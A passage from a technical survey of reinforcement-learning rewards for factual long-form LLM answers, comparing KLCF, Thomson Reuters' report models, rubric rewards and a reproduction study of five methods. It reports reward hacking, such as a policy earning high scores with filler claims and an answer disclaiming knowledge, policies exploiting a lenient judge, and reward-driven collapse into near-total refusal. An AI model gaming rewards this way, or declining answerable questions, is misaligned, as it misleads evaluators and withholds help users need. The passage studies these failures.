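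The next table applies these three weights to the Great Lakes answers. It assumes that the list names all five lakes and that the truthfulness model judges every claim correctly.

| Answer | $S/(1+T)$ | KLCF |
|---|---|---|
| All five lakes | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| A: four correct lakes and Champlain | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| B: two correct lakes | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| B with three filler claims | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| A with three filler claims | 0.78 | 0.89 |

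Under KLCF, filler doesn't raise B's score, and the complete answer scores highest by a clear margin. Filler still raises A's score a little, because three true claims dilute the false one in the truthfulness average.

Li and colleagues varied the weights for Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows precision and recall at 32 on LongWiki, a set of questions about Wikipedia topics, and win rates against the untrained model on LongFact, another set of questions that call for long answers.

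| List recall | List accuracy | Truthfulness | Precision | Recall at 32 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.679 | 0.434 | 49.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone made the policy's answers accurate but sparse, and rewarding only coverage of the list of required facts did not improve precision. Rewarding both raised precision and kept the level of detail steady, which supports using separate terms for truth and coverage. A list of required facts ought to fill gaps better than a count of facts, but these results don't show whether it did, because recall at 32 again measures the amount of detail.

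The list seems to improve both recall and precision modestly over simply counting claims. Li and colleagues trained three policies from a model that had already learned to reason, one with FActScore alone as the reward, one with FActScore plus the number of claims, and one with KLCF. On LongWiki, the policy trained on FActScore alone had a recall at 32 of 0.472 and a precision of 0.647. Adding the number of claims raised recall to 0.616 but lowered precision to 0.568, while KLCF gave 0.663 and 0.597. Counting claims therefore provided most of the gain in recall.

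KLCF also improved an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On LongFact, precision rose from 0.788 to 0.808 and recall at 64 from 0.412 to 0.686. A judge preferred the new answers 97.6% of the time, but this figure may overstate the improvement because the new answers contained far more detail, which AI judges often favour.

KLCF's main practical advantage is speed. Because the list and the truthfulness model are ready before training, scoring an answer needs no searches and takes about 2 seconds, compared with nearly 11 for FActScore or VeriScore under the same conditions.

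### Required points written by experts

Experts can list facts that a model would miss. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe two models that the information company Thomson Reuters trained for legal, tax and news research. The models search databases and write long reports with citations. Several separate rewards apply to these reports, including the following:

- *Completeness.* Experts write a list of points for each question and mark each one as required or helpful. An AI judge checks which points the report covers.
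- *Relevance.* A judge decides whether each claim bears on the question. Another reward covers whole sentences and favours those whose removal would change the advice.
- *Factuality.* A judge compares each claim with the sources cited in the same paragraph. A supported claim gets 1, a partly supported one 0.5, an uncited one 0.1, one with an irrelevant citation 0.05, and one that the source contradicts 0. The reward is the average.

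The third reward measures faithfulness to the cited sources. Adding a citation to an uncited claim lowers the reward by at most 0.1 if the source contradicts the claim and raises it by 0.9 if the source supports it, so citing raises the expected reward whenever the chance of support is above about 10%. During training of the small model, uncited claims fell from 13% to 1% of the total, and supported claims rose from 47% to 65%. The share of contradicted claims hardly changed.

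Completeness was harder to improve. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the small model's reward for clear writing rose steadily, while its reward for completeness stayed fairly flat.

The *Thomson* report emphasises gains over Snowdon, an intermediate version that the company had retrained to change the model's values. On legal questions, for example, the large model's factuality rose from Snowdon's 0.71 to 0.83, but the original open model, Qwen3.5-397B, had scored 0.85. The table therefore compares both finished models with the open models they started from.

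| Questions | Large: factuality | Large: completeness | Small: factuality | Small: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Tax | 0.83 → 0.80 | 0.63 → 0.75 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| Journalism | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.57 |

The large model became more complete in all three fields but no more factual. The small model became more factual in all three and more complete in two. According to a footnote, the factuality reward was used only for the small model, which fits the idea that a separate reward mainly improves its own attribute. But the two models differed in many other ways, and the large one had some earlier training on pairs chosen for factuality. The tests are also small, with 53 legal, 48 tax and 100 journalism questions, so changes of a few points may be due to chance. The small model's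 relevance score on legal questions fell from 0.99 to 0.86, a drop that an average over all attributes could hide.

To combine the attributes into a single test score, the company asked experts which one mattered most to their impression of each of 72 reports. Their answers led to weights of roughly 40% for completeness, 35% for factuality, 20% for relevance and 5% for internal consistency. The experts tended to name the attribute with the most damaging flaws, so the weights partly reflect the faults of the models that wrote the reports.

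### How reliable are lists of criteria?

A rubric still needs a judge to apply it. One Thomson criterion says that a pure opinion can't be the basis of a defamation claim, but an opinion that implies undisclosed facts can. The sentence given as an example of meeting this criterion covers only the first part. Splitting the criterion in two would have made the omission clear.

Franzone and colleagues check completeness without a full list of required points by having a judge compare each answer with an authoritative one. If an appeal is allowed only within thirty days, the answer "Yes, an appeal is allowed" counts as incomplete. This check catches the most serious omission but not a missing secondary point.

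Rubrics often mix attributes as well. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains separate reward models to score legal answers on style, on legal elements such as facts and statutes, and on the chain of reasoning. Each model improved the policy on its own dimension. But the reasoning score combines correctness, completeness, order and lack of repetition, so even a separate score can leave it unclear which fault an answer has.

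*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* sorts expert-written criteria for health questions into five groups, including accuracy and completeness, and trains on one group at a time. Across models of four sizes, this raised the overall score by 0.01 to 0.03 compared with training on a weighted average of all the criteria. The gain is consistent with the paper's argument that averaging cancels out differences between answers. The averaged reward had a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the individual groups, so it provided a weaker training signal.

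In the same experiments, scores depended heavily on the choice of judge. A policy trained on the averaged reward from a judge with 4 billion parameters scored 0.85 with that judge but 0.63 with a judge with 32 billion parameters. The small judge may simply be more lenient, or the policy may have learned to score well with it without meeting the criteria. In either case, the training judge's score was a poor guide to quality.

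The Thomson researchers reduce this problem by using a judge only for what it can determine. Their rubrics for everyday legal questions cover the quality of the reasoning, while separate rewards that can use documents cover correctness. The researchers also score the same answers repeatedly and reject a reward if random variation in its scores obscures the differences between answers.

### Five factuality methods on one model

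Most of these results come from the developers of each method, who chose their own models, questions and measures. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods, first in their original settings as far as possible and then on a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They did not fully reproduce the published results for any of the five.

Two of the methods are FLAME and the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. The other three work as follows:

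- *FactAlign* labels an answer desirable if its F1 at 100 exceeds the model's own average, and also labels individual sentences. It trains on these labels instead of on pairs.
- *KnowRL* gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, with further terms for format and for the accuracy of the reasoning. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $3p - 1$ on average, so declining pays better whenever $p$ is below two-thirds.
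- *FAITH* samples several answers to estimate whether the model knows the answer, writes that estimate into the prompt, and gives a reward between −2 and 2 that depends on it.

The table shows the results on the common model. The first four columns of figures are for biographies, and the last shows accuracy on TruthfulQA. The relevance filter is an AI judge that removes credit for claims that don't address the request.

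| Model | Claims | Precision | Precision, filtered | F1 at 20, filtered | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 17.0% |

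Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. FAITH had higher filtered precision, but this is an artefact of its biographies averaging only three words. FactGRPO raised filtered F1 by 0.017, but this gain was no longer significant when the researchers changed K from 20 to 23.

### Did the rewards cause the problems?

Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward and concluded that the rewards favoured length, format or brevity over factuality. After an adjustment for length, FLAME's reward rated the untrained model's answers above those of FLAME's own model. FactGRPO's reward rated its own model's answers above the others, but only because the others didn't follow the required format.

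They also found that FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims. In one case, the policy's answer disclaimed any knowledge of the garden designer Diego Suarez and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. The policy came from a run that had left out the judge's verdict by mistake. However, the verdict is worth at most 0.1, and including it made no measurable difference.

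This shows that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that training increased it. Compared with the untrained model, FactGRPO made fewer supported but irrelevant claims per answer on biographies (about 1.1, down from 1.4) and more on Alpaca Fact (4.4, up from 4.0). Chen and colleagues reported that win rates fell when they left out the judge, which is better evidence that a policy learns to exploit this kind of reward.

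The reward stage changed very little for any method. Every pipeline except FactAlign's begins with supervised training on example answers, and that stage produced most of the differences from the untrained model. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 23.6% before reinforcement learning and 23.1% after. FAITH's examples were short answers to quiz-like questions, and training on them cut the average biography from 274 words to 3 before its reward was applied. The comparison therefore reflects the example answers more than the rewards.

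### Changes in measurement outweigh changes in training

The relevance filter lowered the precision of the methods that gave long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca Fact. These drops are probably overstated, because in a human check the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

The source of evidence had an even larger effect. When the researchers replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, precision on biographies fell by about 20 points, because the articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web pages had supported. The source also affected whether FLAME and FactGRPO outscored the untrained model. Both scored slightly below it with web search but above it with Wikipedia, significantly so for FactGRPO.

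A developer who uses such a check as a reward must also choose which evidence to check claims against. If Wikipedia were the only evidence, the reward would count most of the web-supported claims as errors and train the policy to make fewer of them.

### Which of the original claims survive

The common test has limits that make its negative result less decisive. Amatya and colleagues trained only small adapters, which are sets of parameters added to the unchanged 8-billion-parameter model. They trained each method once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. Some training budgets were much smaller than the originals, such as FactGRPO's 400 steps, about 11% of the published number. FLAME's example answers came from people and Llama 2 70B rather than from the model in training, although Lin and colleagues had found that using a model's own answers was important.

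The rebuilds in the original settings are more informative about individual claims. For FLAME, Amatya and colleagues trained the full 70-billion-parameter model. Ordinary preference training again lowered precision, from 53.9% to 51.6% on biographies, with a smaller drop on one other test set and a larger drop on another. FLAME beat ordinary training by 2.6 points on biographies, about half the published gain, and by 2.5 on Alpaca Fact. These results support Lin and colleagues' main findings on factuality. They do not support the claim that the method does not reduce helpfulness, because the win rate was 37.7% instead of 51.2%. Part of that gap may come from the use of substitutes for the original reward models, which weren't available.

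FactAlign's published model also passed. Compared with its starting point, it made fewer unsupported claims per answer (12.0 instead of 14.7) and slightly more supported ones (32.4 instead of 30.5). When the researchers trained their own version, F1 at 100 fell by 2.6 points. Their training left out the general-purpose data used in the original, and FactAlign had also reported a small loss without it. So the published model did improve, but the factuality labels alone may not be enough to produce that improvement.

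KnowRL's published model did reduce wrong answers, almost entirely by declining to answer. In the rebuild, the complete recipe didn't have this effect, and the refusal rate stayed at about 0.2%. Four other runs, which skipped the first training stage or used a higher learning rate, ended with refusal rates of 97% to 100%. The reward makes declining the better choice when the chance of a correct answer is below two-thirds, and it can evidently produce either behaviour, depending on details of the training.

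In a rebuild of FAITH, reinforcement learning raised precision by 0.33 points on average, compared with 1.20 in the matching published experiment. The model almost never declined a question, although FAITH had classified 17% to 56% of the questions in each set as ones the model couldn't answer. The rebuild omitted a final step that corrects answers using retrieved documents, so it doesn't test the much larger gain published for the full system.

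The results in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* remain largely untested. A run with a tenth of the training raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca Fact, compared with published gains of about 20 points, and the number of supported claims fell instead of rising. A full-length run may or may not close the gap. Amatya and colleagues didn't test KLCF or Thomson, so the evidence that a reward can improve both truth and coverage in long answers still comes mainly from the developers of such rewards.
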